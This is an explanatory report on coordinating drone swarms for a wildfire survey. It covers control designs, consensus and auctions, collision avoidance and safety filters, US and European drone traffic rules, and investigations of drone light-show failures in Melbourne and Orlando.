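The fire service could let the drones discard one another's extreme estimates of wind or air pressure, because they all measure these and can correct a mistake in the next round. It should not let them delete a drone's report of fire because the others disagree. A disputed report should trigger one more look, from another angle or with a different sensor, and go to the supervisor if the dispute remains. To keep a faulty drone from sending the others on endless checks, the service might stop checking a drone's reports automatically after three prove false. The supervisor would still see that drone's later reports, marked as doubtful, and could decide whether to send another drone to check them.

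## Choosing how the drones coordinate

When the supervisor asks for a second look at a disputed fire, one of the 20 drones has to leave its work and go. A computer on the ground can pick the drone, or a lead drone can pick one from its group. The drones can also bid for the job, or each can follow a local rule such as "go if no drone you can hear is nearer". *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) ranks these four designs from most to least centralised.

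| Design | Who decides | Data that must flow | If a drone or link fails | What the supervisor can foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | One computer, usually on the ground | Every drone's status in, orders for every drone out | The planner reassigns a lost drone's work, but a cut-off drone gets no new orders. If the planner fails, replanning stops | Nearly everything, because the plan exists before the drones fly it |
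| Hierarchy with leaders | Lead drones, within orders from above | Status to the leader, summaries up, tasks down | Losing a leader strands its group until another drone takes over | Which group works where, but not each drone's route |
| Voting or auction | The drones together | Values, votes or bids | The others carry on, but a missed message can leave them with different results | The procedure, but seldom the winner |
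| Local rules | Each drone for itself | Neighbours' positions and velocities | Neighbours adjust, and a divided flock carries on as two | The general behaviour, but no single drone's path |

### Planners and leaders

Terrain is a bigger problem for a central planner than the amount of data it needs, which people often object to. A drone behind a ridge can't report to the planner or receive its orders. In the wildfire survey, the 20 drones' status messages use only a third of 1 per cent of the capacity of the link to the ground, and those of 500 drones would use 8 per cent.

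A hierarchy can get messages past the ridge. Suppose the 20 drones form four groups of five, and each leader flies high enough to reach both its group and the ground station. The ground station then communicates directly with four drones instead of 20. If a leader crashes, the group needs a rule for replacing it, such as "the lowest-numbered drone takes over".

That rule fails if the old leader is still flying but some of its group can't receive its messages. The group then has two leaders, which may send drones to the same place. Requiring a leader to have the support of three of the five drones, including itself, prevents this, because two separate parts of the group can't both contain three. But if the group splits into parts of two, two and one, it has no leader, so the drones need standing instructions.

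### Agreeing on a number

Drones sometimes need a common figure, such as a wind speed for working out when to turn home. They can reach one by repeated averaging. In each round, every drone *i* updates its value *x* like this:

new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + ε × sum over neighbours *j* of (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

The step size ε sets how far a drone moves towards its neighbours. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) proves that the drones' values converge if ε is smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has, and if information can travel from every drone to every other, directly or through relays. If all links work equally in both directions, the drones converge on the average of their starting values.

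Suppose four drones along a valley measure winds of 6, 8, 10 and 16 metres per second, and each hears only the drones next to it. No drone has more than two neighbours, so ε must be below 0.5. With ε at 0.4, the values change as follows:

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| 15 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

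Too large a step size can keep drones from agreeing. If two drones that hear only each other start at 6 and 10 with ε at 1, they swap values in every round and never agree. With ε at 1.2, their values move further apart each round. A step size that works for drones spread along a valley can fail when they gather over one fire, because each drone then has more neighbours.

If the link between B and C is down from the start, A and B settle on 7 while C and D settle on 13. Each pair agrees, so the drones can't detect the split from the values within their pair. Links can come and go, though. For a related averaging rule, *Degree Fluctuations and the Convergence Time of Consensus Algorithms* (2011) notes that agreement still follows if the links that appear within each fixed number of rounds together connect everyone. Its general upper bound on the time this takes for 20 drones is a constant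 times more than 10²⁶ rounds, even if the network is connected in every round. Real networks can reach agreement far faster, as the valley example shows, but a designer has to measure how fast.

A drone with a broken receiver can pull the others towards its own value, just as the drone that kept sending 500 metres did. If D can send but not receive, the other three drift towards 16. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe the same effect with a deliberate leader, which keeps its value while the others come to agree with it. A supervisor could use this to steer the group through one drone, but two such leaders with different values would prevent agreement. If links work both ways but are stronger in one direction, the group settles on a weighted average, as *AI-Driven Consensus* (2025) explains, so some drones' measurements count for more than others'.

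### Bidding for sectors

Averaging is no use for dividing up work, since half of one sector and half of another is not a sensible assignment. An auction suits this better. Suppose three drones have to share three sectors, and each calculates how many minutes it would take to reach them:

| Drone | North | Road | Valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6 |

In the simplest auction, the drones send one another these times, and the lowest time wins. A gets the north, which takes it 3 minutes. The lowest remaining time is C's 6 minutes for the valley, so C gets the valley and B is left with the road, which takes it 9 minutes. The total is 18 minutes, but it would have been 14 if B had taken the north and A the road.

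The drones find the better division if each bids the time it would lose by taking its second choice. A would lose 1 minute by taking the road instead of the north, while B would lose 5. B therefore wins the north, A takes the road and C takes the valley. With more drones and sectors, drones that lose a sector bid again for another, which takes more rounds of messages.

The drones don't need an auctioneer if they all receive every bid and apply the same rule, including the same rule for ties. But if A misses B's bid, A's software calculates that A has won the north, so both drones fly there and leave the road unwatched. A drone can also win sectors it can't reach in time if its software ignores a headwind and bids too low.

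A supervisor can rarely predict which drone will win an auction, but can use the recorded bids to explain the result afterwards. Drones that follow local rules leave no such record unless the designers add one.

### Flocking

Reynolds's rules for avoiding collisions, matching velocity and staying close are now usually called separation, alignment and cohesion. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) adapted the rules for real drones, which receive their neighbours' positions late and can't stop instantly.

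Each drone in their model adds up several velocities. It starts with its current direction at the flock's chosen speed. For each neighbour closer than a set distance, it adds a push away:

push = gain × (set distance − actual distance)

For example, if the gain is 0.2 per second and the set distance is 25 metres, a neighbour 15 metres away produces a push of 2 metres per second.

The alignment rule limits how different two drones' velocities may be, and the limit depends on how much room they have to brake. Except at very short range, it is

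√(2*ar* − *a*²/*p*²)

where *r* is the remaining braking distance, *a* is the preferred deceleration and *p* is another gain. If *a* is 2 metres per second squared and *p* is 1 per second, the drones may differ by 6 metres per second with 10 metres left, but by only 4 with 5 metres left. A drone that exceeds the limit corrects part of the excess.

The model has no cohesion rule. Instead, virtual walls around a square arena keep the drones together by turning them back. Drones treat a wall as if it were another drone flying inwards.

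This leaves 11 settings to choose. The team used an evolutionary search, which ran 15,000 simulated ten-minute flights for each flock speed and repeatedly varied the best settings. The settings it found kept the flock tighter but allowed an occasional collision, so the team strengthened the push between drones by hand before flying real ones.

They then flew 30 drones at the same height, at 4 to 8 metres per second, in arenas 200 to 260 metres across. Each drone ran the rules on its own computer, found its position by satellite and broadcast it to the others. The selected flights reported in the paper lasted 10 to 15 minutes without a collision. In an empty square, the flock sometimes circled and sometimes shuttled between opposite corners, although the rules specify neither pattern. A supervisor could have predicted that the drones would stay inside the square, but it would have been harder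 to predict where any one of them would be a minute later.

The result doesn't transfer easily to the wildfire survey, where 20 drones spread over 100 square kilometres are about 2.2 kilometres apart. In the flocking flights, reception was nearly perfect within 20 metres, but large gaps appeared beyond 50 metres. Survey drones also have to stay apart, so flocking would matter mainly when several converge on one fire or return to land.

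### How many neighbours each drone needs

If 20 drones all send messages directly to one another, they need 20 × 19, or 380, one-way links. A swarm of 500 needs 249,500, or only 3,000 if each drone listens to just six neighbours.

A radio broadcast reaches every drone in range at once, so the number of transmissions grows more slowly than the number of links, but each drone still has to handle the messages it receives. Vásárhelyi and colleagues' drones each broadcast 11 status messages a second, each carrying 46 bytes of data, and nearby drones typically received only 40 to 80 per cent of them. If 500 drones within range of one another did this, each would have to handle up to 5,489 messages a second. Listening to only six neighbours would cut this to 66.

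However, agreement is slower when each drone has few neighbours. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give an example of 20 members in a ring, each linked to the nearest four. With ε at 0.2, their disagreement shrinks by about 10 per cent per round, so it can take 46 rounds to fall to 1 per cent of its starting level. Twenty fully linked drones with ε at 0.05 reach the exact average in one round. Scharre suggests voting or auctions for swarms whose links carry little data, but a designer has to consider the number of rounds as well as message size.

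Adding a few long links helps a swarm reach agreement faster. In a network of 1,000 members with ten links each, randomly rewiring some links can increase the measure that governs the speed of agreement by a factor of more than 1,500. Drones can't always use this, because long radio links are usually the first to fail.

### From forests to crowded airspace

A Chinese team led by Xin Zhou tested how drones coordinate among obstacles in 2022. ScienceAlert describes ten drones finding their own way through a bamboo forest, past branches and bushes and over uneven ground. Each carried stereo cameras and a computer that processed their images and communicated with the other drones, according to DroneXL (2022). The forest is closer to wildfire conditions than an empty field is, but the ten drones flew much nearer to one another than the drones in the survey.

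Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, distinguish flocking from traffic, in which each drone heads for its own destination and adjusts to avoid conflicts with the others. They tested traffic with 100 drones in flight and 2,500 in simulation. The wildfire survey is mostly traffic, so this test is more relevant to it than the flocking flights are, even though the test airspace was denser.

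*SwarmNxt* (Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested drones that plan their own paths and send them to one another. Six drones flew for about two hours in total in a room 8 metres square without colliding, often crossing paths at several metres per second. In another test, four drones used their own cameras to avoid obstacles for 30 minutes, also without a collision. The room made communication easy, with only 0.2 per cent of messages lost. The drones also didn't have to work out their own positions, because a motion-capture system tracked them and a central computer sent them the results.

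### The case for central control

Stanford Engineering's *Who will control the swarm?* describes a plan by the university's Platform Lab to control drones and cars from large data centres. John Ousterhout, the lab's faculty director, argues that programs are easier to write when all the data is in one place. A data centre also has more computing power than a drone, and engineers can improve its software without replacing or refitting every aircraft. The lab would still keep stability control and last-moment collision avoidance on board, because they need a response in less than a millisecond.

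The article predates 2020 and states that much of the necessary infrastructure did not exist. More recent evidence comes from Vásárhelyi (2026), who recalls in *Drone Swarms* that his team "blindly believed" in decentralised control and founded a company in 2015 to commercialise its research. Little demand for large decentralised swarms developed, and the company moved into drone shows, which use central control. He says centrally controlled groups can already reach several thousand drones.

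His reasons are that a central plan can be optimised for the whole group and that engineers can repeat a flight exactly, which makes it easier to test and certify. The drones can also be simpler and cheaper because they don't have to make complex decisions. Deciding on board takes more computing power. On Toumieh and colleagues' drones, judging distances from camera images took up 95 per cent of each drone's graphics processor.

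Vásárhelyi runs a drone-show company, so he has a commercial interest in central control, though he has also spent decades researching the alternative. The success of drone shows is only limited evidence that central control would suit a wildfire survey, because show designers know every movement in advance and keep the drones within reliable radio range. Drones surveying a wildfire have to change their plan in response to what they find, sometimes while behind a ridge that can block radio signals.

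Those conditions favour distributed coordination. Scharre argues that drones that decide locally react faster and cope better with broken communications, although the group may find a worse solution and be harder to predict. In the survey, a cut-off group could agree to cover a gap immediately. A central planner might find a better arrangement but couldn't send it to them.

### Does a distributed swarm have a single point of failure?

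People often say that distributed swarms have no single point of failure. Vásárhelyi told ABC News that once the drones have their task, "we can switch off the ground control station, we can burn it" (*Data on animal movements help Hungarian researchers create a swarm*). In his 2026 article, he says only that there is no such point "at control level".

The qualification matters because drones that make decisions separately can still depend on the same equipment. Toumieh and colleagues call their system's planning decentralised, but not the system as a whole, because every drone gets its position through one computer. If that computer failed, all six drones would lose track of their positions. Outdoors, satellite positioning replaces that computer, but the drones still depend on a shared system. Slides from Skybrush (2024), the drone-control platform that Vásárhelyi's company develops, list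 satellite positioning with ground corrections among the Hungarian fleet's equipment. The fleet would still depend on satellite positioning if its ground control station were burned.

Communication can have a weak point too. If one drone above a ridge relays every message between two halves of the swarm, losing that drone cuts the halves off from each other, whichever coordination method they use. The averaging example has a weak point even at the control level, because one drone with a broken receiver can pull every drone's estimate to the wrong wind speed.

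A buyer can test a supplier's claim that a swarm will keep working after losing a part by disabling the ground station, the correction signal, the busiest relay and one drone's receiver, one at a time, during a trial. The claim is true only for the parts whose loss doesn't stop the remaining drones from doing the job. Faults that affect many drones at once need separate tests.

### Combining the designs

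Vásárhelyi recommends a hybrid that keeps as much central control as possible. He would decentralise only where there is a clear benefit, such as for last-minute collision avoidance, resolving local conflicts, processing sensor data and tasks that require drones to adapt together. Scharre suggests that a swarm could also change how it coordinates during a mission, using a central planner when communication links are good and local decisions when they are not.

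For the wildfire survey, a hybrid might work like this:

- Before take-off, a central planner divides the area and the supervisor approves the division.
- While drones are in contact with the ground, the planner reassigns sectors when one drops out.
- Drones that can hear one another but not the ground auction uncovered sectors among themselves, within the approved area.
- A drone that hears nobody works in its own sector until its battery or its instructions require it to return.
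- Every drone keeps its distance from the others by a local rule, whoever assigned its task.

The difficulty comes when contact returns. Suppose drone B has been behind a ridge for five minutes and has won the north sector in an auction. The planner received nothing from the group in that time and sent drone E to the north. Both assignments are valid under the rules that produced them.

The hybrid therefore needs a rule for merging the two plans. B and E could finish the cells they are photographing, which takes at most 10 seconds, and report what they have covered. The planner would then issue one new plan, numbered so that the drones can ignore older orders that arrive late. Until every drone has confirmed the new plan's number, the supervisor's screen should show who or what assigned each drone's current task, and when.

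## Keeping drones apart from each other and from other aircraft

When drones B and E both arrive over the north sector, they have to avoid each other while the planner determines which of them should be there. They also have to avoid a helicopter carrying water across the sector, and the planner has no control over the helicopter's pilot.

### How much room two drones need

A drone flying at 10 metres per second that takes 0.2 seconds to react travels 2 metres before it starts to brake. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 10 metres to stop. Two drones meeting head-on therefore need 24 metres between them. If each drone's position may be 2 metres wrong, they need another 4 metres, or 28 in total:

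separation = 2 × (speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)) + 2 × position error

Speed matters most because the braking distance grows with its square. At 20 metres per second, the same two drones need 92 metres.

Drones can fly closer together if they share their planned tracks. Without E's, B has to allow for E turning towards it. If both have shared straight, parallel tracks and can keep within 1 metre of them, the tracks need to be only 6 metres apart (4 for position error and 2 for wandering), plus the width of a drone. This spacing works only while both drones keep to their tracks, since B has no room to stop if E swerves to miss a bird.

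B has to start braking at a greater distance if its data on E's position is old. If E's last message is a second old, E may be 10 metres closer than B's map shows, so B has to start braking when the map shows 38 metres. B can instead estimate E's current position from its last reported position and velocity. But if E has braked or turned since then, the estimate could be wrong by 2.5 metres after one second and 10 metres after two.

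One-second gaps in reception are not rare. At the worst reception typical of nearby drones in the flocking flights, a drone would miss all of a neighbour's messages in about one second out of every 275, even if the losses were independent. Behind a ridge, losses cluster, so the gaps last longer.

### Separating paths by place and time

A planner can keep drones apart by reserving each piece of airspace for one drone at a time. Suppose two tracks cross, and the planner reserves the 28 metres on either side of the crossing. A drone takes 5.6 seconds to fly through those 56 metres. If wind can make the drone 5 seconds early or late, the reservation has to last 15.6 seconds, so about 230 drones an hour can use the crossing. If the drone can be 30 seconds early or late, only 54 an hour can.

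Each drone also needs somewhere to wait if it misses its slot, and the planner has to keep other drones out of that place too.

The planner can also give drones different heights. The fire service's limits of 60 to 110 metres above the ground leave room for six layers, 10 metres apart. However, a drone 60 metres above a hillside is level with one 100 metres above the valley if the hillside is 40 metres higher. The planner therefore has to measure the layers from a common reference, such as sea level, and check separately that each drone stays within its limits above the ground.

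### Sharing the avoidance equally

Reciprocal velocity avoidance handles conflicts that the plan does not cover. Each drone calculates which velocities would bring it too close to a neighbour within the next few seconds. It then finds the smallest change in the two drones' relative velocity that would prevent this, and makes half of that change itself.

Suppose B and E are 100 metres apart, flying straight at each other at 10 metres per second, and have to pass at least 10 metres apart. They would meet in 5 seconds, so they have to move sideways relative to each other at about 2 metres per second. Each moves to its own right at 1 metre per second.

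If both drones made the full change, each would soon detect that its path was clear and turn back, and the conflict would return. Having each drone make only half the change prevents this oscillation. The drones also need a convention for which side to pass on, because if B moves to its right and E to its left, they are still on a collision course.

Each neighbour rules out some velocities, and the drone picks the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one. In a crowd, the neighbours may together rule out every velocity. The software then usually picks the velocity that breaks the limits least, and the guarantee no longer applies.

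The guarantee also assumes that both drones know each other's position and velocity exactly, follow the same rule and can change velocity instantly. If E does nothing, the two pass 5 metres apart, and position errors can reduce that gap by 4 metres. Starting late is worse, because at 20 metres apart each drone has to change its velocity by about 5 metres per second. Accelerating at 5 metres per second squared, they need one second to do this, which is all the time they have.

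### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much safety margin is left. For two drones, the margin *h* can be the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. The rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The margin can shrink at a rate of at most α times its current size, so it can keep getting smaller but never reaches zero.

Suppose two drones must stay at least 8 metres apart, to allow for 4 metres of position error and the 4 metres they fly before reacting. With α at 0.5 per second, drones 48 metres apart have a margin of 40 metres and may close at up to 20 metres per second. The limit falls to 10 metres per second when they are 28 metres apart, and to 2 metres per second at 12 metres.

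The designer has to choose α to suit the aircraft. With α at 0.5, two drones that start at full speed each have to brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, which is the most they can manage. With α at 2, the rule would allow full speed until they were 18 metres apart, but they would need 20 metres to stop. The inequality would still look like a proof of safety, even though the drones couldn't brake hard enough to satisfy it.

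### The safety filter and who checks it

A safety filter sits between a complex controller, such as a learned planner, and the motors. Many times a second, it takes the command *u*₀ that the controller wants and sends on the command *u* that

minimises |*u* − *u*₀|², subject to the inequality for every neighbour

If the controller's command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes the command only as much as needed to make it safe. The supplier can update the planner without having to prove the whole planner safe again, as long as the filter and the aircraft stay the same.

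The filter is small enough for an engineer who did not write the controller to check it line by line, including the numbers in it. A drone with a full payload and a cold battery may brake at 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, so someone has to measure the braking under the worst conditions the fire service allows. The fire service should ask who measured it, and what the filter does when no command satisfies every limit.

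A correct filter can still stop the drones from doing their job. If B and E meet head-on while flying straight ahead, the safe command closest to "forward" may be "stop". Both then hover until their batteries run low. A rule such as "the drone with the lower number goes first" breaks this deadlock. Drones can also oscillate. This happens when the controller keeps pushing a drone towards its target and the filter keeps pushing it back, or when late messages make two drones repeatedly dodge to the same side. Having each drone keep to its chosen side for a few seconds usually helps.

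The filter can also conflict with the mission. A drone trying to photograph the fire edge may never reach it because the filter keeps steering it away from its neighbours. Another may get trapped between a neighbour and the 100-metre margin around the village. In that case, the fire service might rank avoiding a collision above staying out of the margin, and have the drone report that it entered. The drones should record every time the filter changes their course. If this happens every minute, the planner is probably sending too many drones to the same place.

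### How much a collision-free test proves

Drones have flown without collisions in tests that gave them very different amounts of space. Vásárhelyi and colleagues' 30 flocking drones had about 1,300 to 2,300 square metres each, while the six drones in Toumieh and colleagues' room had about 11 square metres each. Survey drones have far more space on average, but not when several converge on one fire.

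The two collision-free hours in that room are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 1.5 collisions an hour in the same conditions. Showing that the rate is below one collision per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a collision. Even that would be weak evidence about drones flying outdoors with 2-metre position errors and a ridge between them.

A drone that avoids other drones can still hit obstacles. AOPA (2025), the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, cites a report that two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing over 50 pounds, crashed into the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Debris fell into two car parks but injured nobody. AOPA declined to guess at the cause but thought two such crashes pointed to a systemic problem.

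### Sharing plans between operators

A power company may be inspecting its lines beside the fire with its own drones. Its planner and the fire service's planner cannot keep their drones apart unless they exchange plans. In the United States, the system for this is UAS traffic management (UTM), where UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft system, the official term for a drone and its equipment. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the FAA sets the rules and operators coordinate flights through outside service suppliers.

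Before a flight, an operator declares what airspace its drone will use and when. Software compares this plan with other operators' plans, and if two overlap, someone changes a route or a time. During the flight, conformance monitoring checks that each drone stays in its declared airspace. Under the FAA's proposed rules, operators could hire a company for these services or provide their own, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

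Plan sharing loses much of its value without this monitoring, because an operator's plan doesn't show when a drone has drifted off it. The FAA warns that unreliable command links weaken both measures, making them more suitable at first for dense and controlled airspace than for rural areas, according to TTP's *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, a consultancy's summary of the proposal. Wildfires often burn where the links are poor.

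Companies already share plans in North Texas, where GAO staff watched them make deliveries. After the companies committed to a common standard for exchanging data, the FAA concluded from this trial that industry can run many parts of UTM itself. Drones flown by a power company that has not adopted the standard would be invisible to the system, as would most crewed aircraft. According to General Aviation News (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents recreational pilots, describes UTM as "strictly a drone-to-drone service" that doesn't work with air traffic control's technology.

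Europe's equivalent, U-space, tries to include crewed aircraft. In airspace that a country has designated as U-space, drone operators need authorization from a service provider for each flight, and crewed aircraft not under air traffic control must make their positions electronically visible to the providers. These requirements don't apply at a fire outside the designated airspace.

### When two swarms use different software

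Shared plans may not prevent a close encounter between two swarms whose avoidance rules differ. Suppose the fire service's drones make only half of each change needed to avoid another drone, leaving the other drone to make the rest, while the power company's drones are designed to keep their course while others go round them. The pair in the earlier example would then pass 5 metres apart instead of 10. If the power company's drone dodged to its left while the fire service's drone dodged to its right, they could collide.

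The fire service's drones can treat any unfamiliar drone as uncooperative and make the entire course change themselves. This takes more room, and it still fails if the other drone moves the same way. To avoid collisions dependably, the two swarms need to exchange positions and planned movements in a common format, and agree on which drone moves and to which side.

Airliners already use a common collision-avoidance system, which recommends compatible manoeuvres to their pilots. The FAA has funded a version for small drones, and in 2023 it asked for comments on combining that version with a radio link between drones. According to GAO, work to adapt the system is still at an early stage, and FAA officials have no long-term plan for the link because they expect industry to decide what it needs.

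### Detecting crewed aircraft

Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their satellite-derived position, height and velocity at least once a second. A drone with an ADS-B In receiver can detect these aircraft from a few miles away. By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drones to fly beyond visual line of sight, and most relied on ADS-B In. US rules generally forbid drones to transmit ADS-B themselves because large numbers of them could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. Crewed aircraft therefore generally can't detect drones this way.

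For aircraft that don't broadcast, GAO describes three other kinds of sensor:

| Method | What it adds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Can look in every direction | Confuses birds with aircraft; clouds get in the way |
| Microphones | Recognise engines and propellers | Pick up wind and traffic noise |
| Ground radar | Works day and night | Can have a short range and is hard to move |

Wildfires make several of these weaknesses worse. Smoke blocks cameras, wind drowns out engine noise, and hills block both radar and ADS-B signals. Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest arrangement today is ADS-B plus a second kind of sensor, but a drone company objected that the extra weight makes collisions more dangerous.

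Suppose a helicopter approaches at 50 metres per second. A drone 110 metres up takes 20 seconds to descend to 10 metres at 5 metres per second. If its software needs another 5 seconds to confirm that the object is an aircraft, the drone has to detect the helicopter 1,250 metres away. If a ridge hides the helicopter until it is 500 metres away, the drone has only 10 seconds, spends 5 of them confirming, and gets a quarter of the way down. If a swarm descends all at once, its drones can no longer rely on flying at different heights to stay apart, so they have to be far enough apart horizontally before they start.

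### Who gives way under the proposed Part 108

Under current US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, a drone has to give way to every other aircraft. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, mostly at or below 400 feet. It would give these drones right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions that FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) sets out. A drone would still have to give way if the crewed aircraft

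- broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative,
- is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports,
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- is over the most densely populated category of land.

*FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), from NAAA, the US association of agricultural pilots, explains that drones would have priority over all aircraft in "shielded areas", even those broadcasting their position. These areas include the space within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. NAAA calls this priority the most dangerous provision for people who fly low, including firefighting crews.

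The FAA wants to make routine drone flights possible without requiring every aircraft to broadcast its position or every drone to detect aircraft that don't. It considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* quotes the agency's conclusion that this "was not tenable" because of the cost and burden. Instead, the FAA plans to define a cheap portable beacon that pilots could carry to keep their right of way. Drones would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most populated areas. The FAA proposes the stricter rule in Class B and C because low-flying aircraft are most concentrated there.

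Pilots object that they can't give way to drones they can't see. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The chance of a pilot spotting a small drone was far below 50 per cent in every case, and well under 10 per cent for the kind hobbyists fly. Existing rules also give priority to the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and many drones, unlike aeroplanes, can stop in mid-air.

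AOPA also disputes that few crewed aircraft fly low outside busy airspace, citing crop-dusting, seaplanes, inspections and emergency services. At least 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system and can't carry ordinary ADS-B Out. Pilots might also cross from one population category to another without noticing that the right of way has changed. AOPA wants every drone flying beyond visual line of sight to detect all crewed aircraft in all airspace, and would accept drone priority only in a few cases, such as when a drone is hovering close to a structure to inspect it.

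More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments the FAA received on the proposal discussed right of way. Some commenters said that equipment for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position would be prohibitively expensive and that its value was unproven. Others wanted all low-flying crewed aircraft to broadcast their position. NBAA, the US trade association for business aviation, said the industry supports beacons for everyone, but its members were worried about giving drones priority over aircraft without beacons.

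The pilots have the stronger argument on safety, because a right-of-way rule keeps aircraft apart only if the one that has to yield can detect the other. The FAA itself told GAO that a similar recommendation from its 2022 advisory committee did not account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military aircraft that switch it off. Portable beacons would help, but pilots can't rely on them yet. Department of Transportation tests found that a beacon's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure could each weaken the signal, and together could multiply the loss. In December 2025, department officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

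Who should pay and where drones need the extra sensors are still open questions. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the FAA confuses the risk to people on the ground with the risk of a midair collision. The number of people below affects how much harm a falling drone can do, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are flying overhead. CSIS would require drones to detect other aircraft independently wherever they have a meaningful chance of meeting one that isn't broadcasting its position. That test would cover a wildfire in an empty valley where helicopters are flying low, but the proposed population categories would not.

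The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, with the first parts of this system working by about 2035. This requires a new two-way technology, because drones can generally only receive ADS-B signals, not send them. GAO's main finding, published in February 2026, was that the FAA had not set out specific actions, clear roles or technical milestones for developing this technology, and that its roadmap for detect-and-avoid had no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said this was because they had limited resources and had put them into the new rule and waivers. GAO recommended that the FAA set roles, costs and milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

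In January 2026, the FAA reopened comments for two weeks on right of way and beacons in its proposed Part 108 drone rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that the Transportation Department's chief of staff told a drone industry event that the published proposal "is very much what's coming".

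A fire service can set stricter limits than the rule requires. For the wildfire survey, it could require the drones to give way to every crewed aircraft, whether or not it is broadcasting, and have the air commander warn the supervisor before a helicopter enters the valley. The drones would then start to descend before their own sensors detected the helicopter.

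## Planning for lost links, lost position and bad weather

A warning that a helicopter is coming helps only the drones that receive it. A drone that misses the warning because it is behind a ridge has to rely on a failsafe, an action it takes by itself after a fault, such as hovering, landing or returning. The person who chooses the failsafe before take-off usually plans for a single faulty drone, but at light shows in Melbourne, Orlando and Sydney, dozens or hundreds of drones had problems at the same time.

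### Melbourne, July 2023

*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (ATSB, 2025) is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on a show of remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) over Victoria Harbour on 14 July 2023. The 500 drones weighed 725 grams each, flew as close as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. The manufacturer set a wind limit of 8 metres per second.

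Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured a wind of 7 metres per second at ground level. The pilot pointed out that nobody knew the wind at show height. The operator's wind plan gave the option of sending up one drone to measure it, but the crew's checklists didn't mention this and nobody did it. The pilot had also spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show clear of a boat's mast, and the port authority had allowed only a 15-minute slot. The pilot answered "terrified" when the copilot read out the last checklist item, which was about the pilot's confidence.

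- 18:30:15: The pilot ordered the launch.
- 18:30:35: The ground station displayed a wind of 9.9 metres per second. No alarm sounded.
- 18:30:42: The copilot noticed more than 50 drones reporting that they were out of position.
- 18:31:11: The swarm automatically set off for the show area. By then, 123 drones had reported errors.
- 18:31:43: The pilot ordered the drones to hold position but had not selected any, so the order went to none of them.
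- 18:31:48: A second order reached every drone still connected.
- 18:32:30 to 18:32:50: The ground station lost contact with almost 400 drones.

As the drones moved out over the harbour, the displayed wind speed rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. Their motors could not keep them both aloft and in position. Most sank towards the water while the screen still listed them as holding position. Nobody was hurt, but the operator lost 427 drones, of which divers recovered 236.

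The ground station calculated the wind from the drones' tilt and motor speed and showed it in a corner of the screen. Neither pilot knew about the display, because it came with a software update on which the operator gave no formal training. Both said they would have ended the show if they had seen the figure. The ATSB said the lack of an alarm increased the risk, but didn't class it as a cause because it couldn't tell whether an alarm would have helped a crew who didn't know about the display. It still recommended that the manufacturer add one.

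### Orlando, December 2024

On 21 December 2024, a show with 500 drones of about a kilogram each went wrong in light wind over Lake Eola in Orlando. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones had failed to accept the launch data. The crew got all 500 onto the network five minutes before the show, restarted the fleet and removed two drones that still had faults.

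At take-off, around 18:30, the layers of drones rose unevenly. The crew had not sent the file containing the final flight paths. As the drones moved to form their first picture, some collided and fell.

The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the agency found that the pilot had placed the centre of the show about 5 metres from its correct position, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths. The show was also rotated by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment moved it about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The NTSB gave the misplaced centre as the probable cause. The operator, Sky Elements, had no formal procedure for a second person to check these settings.

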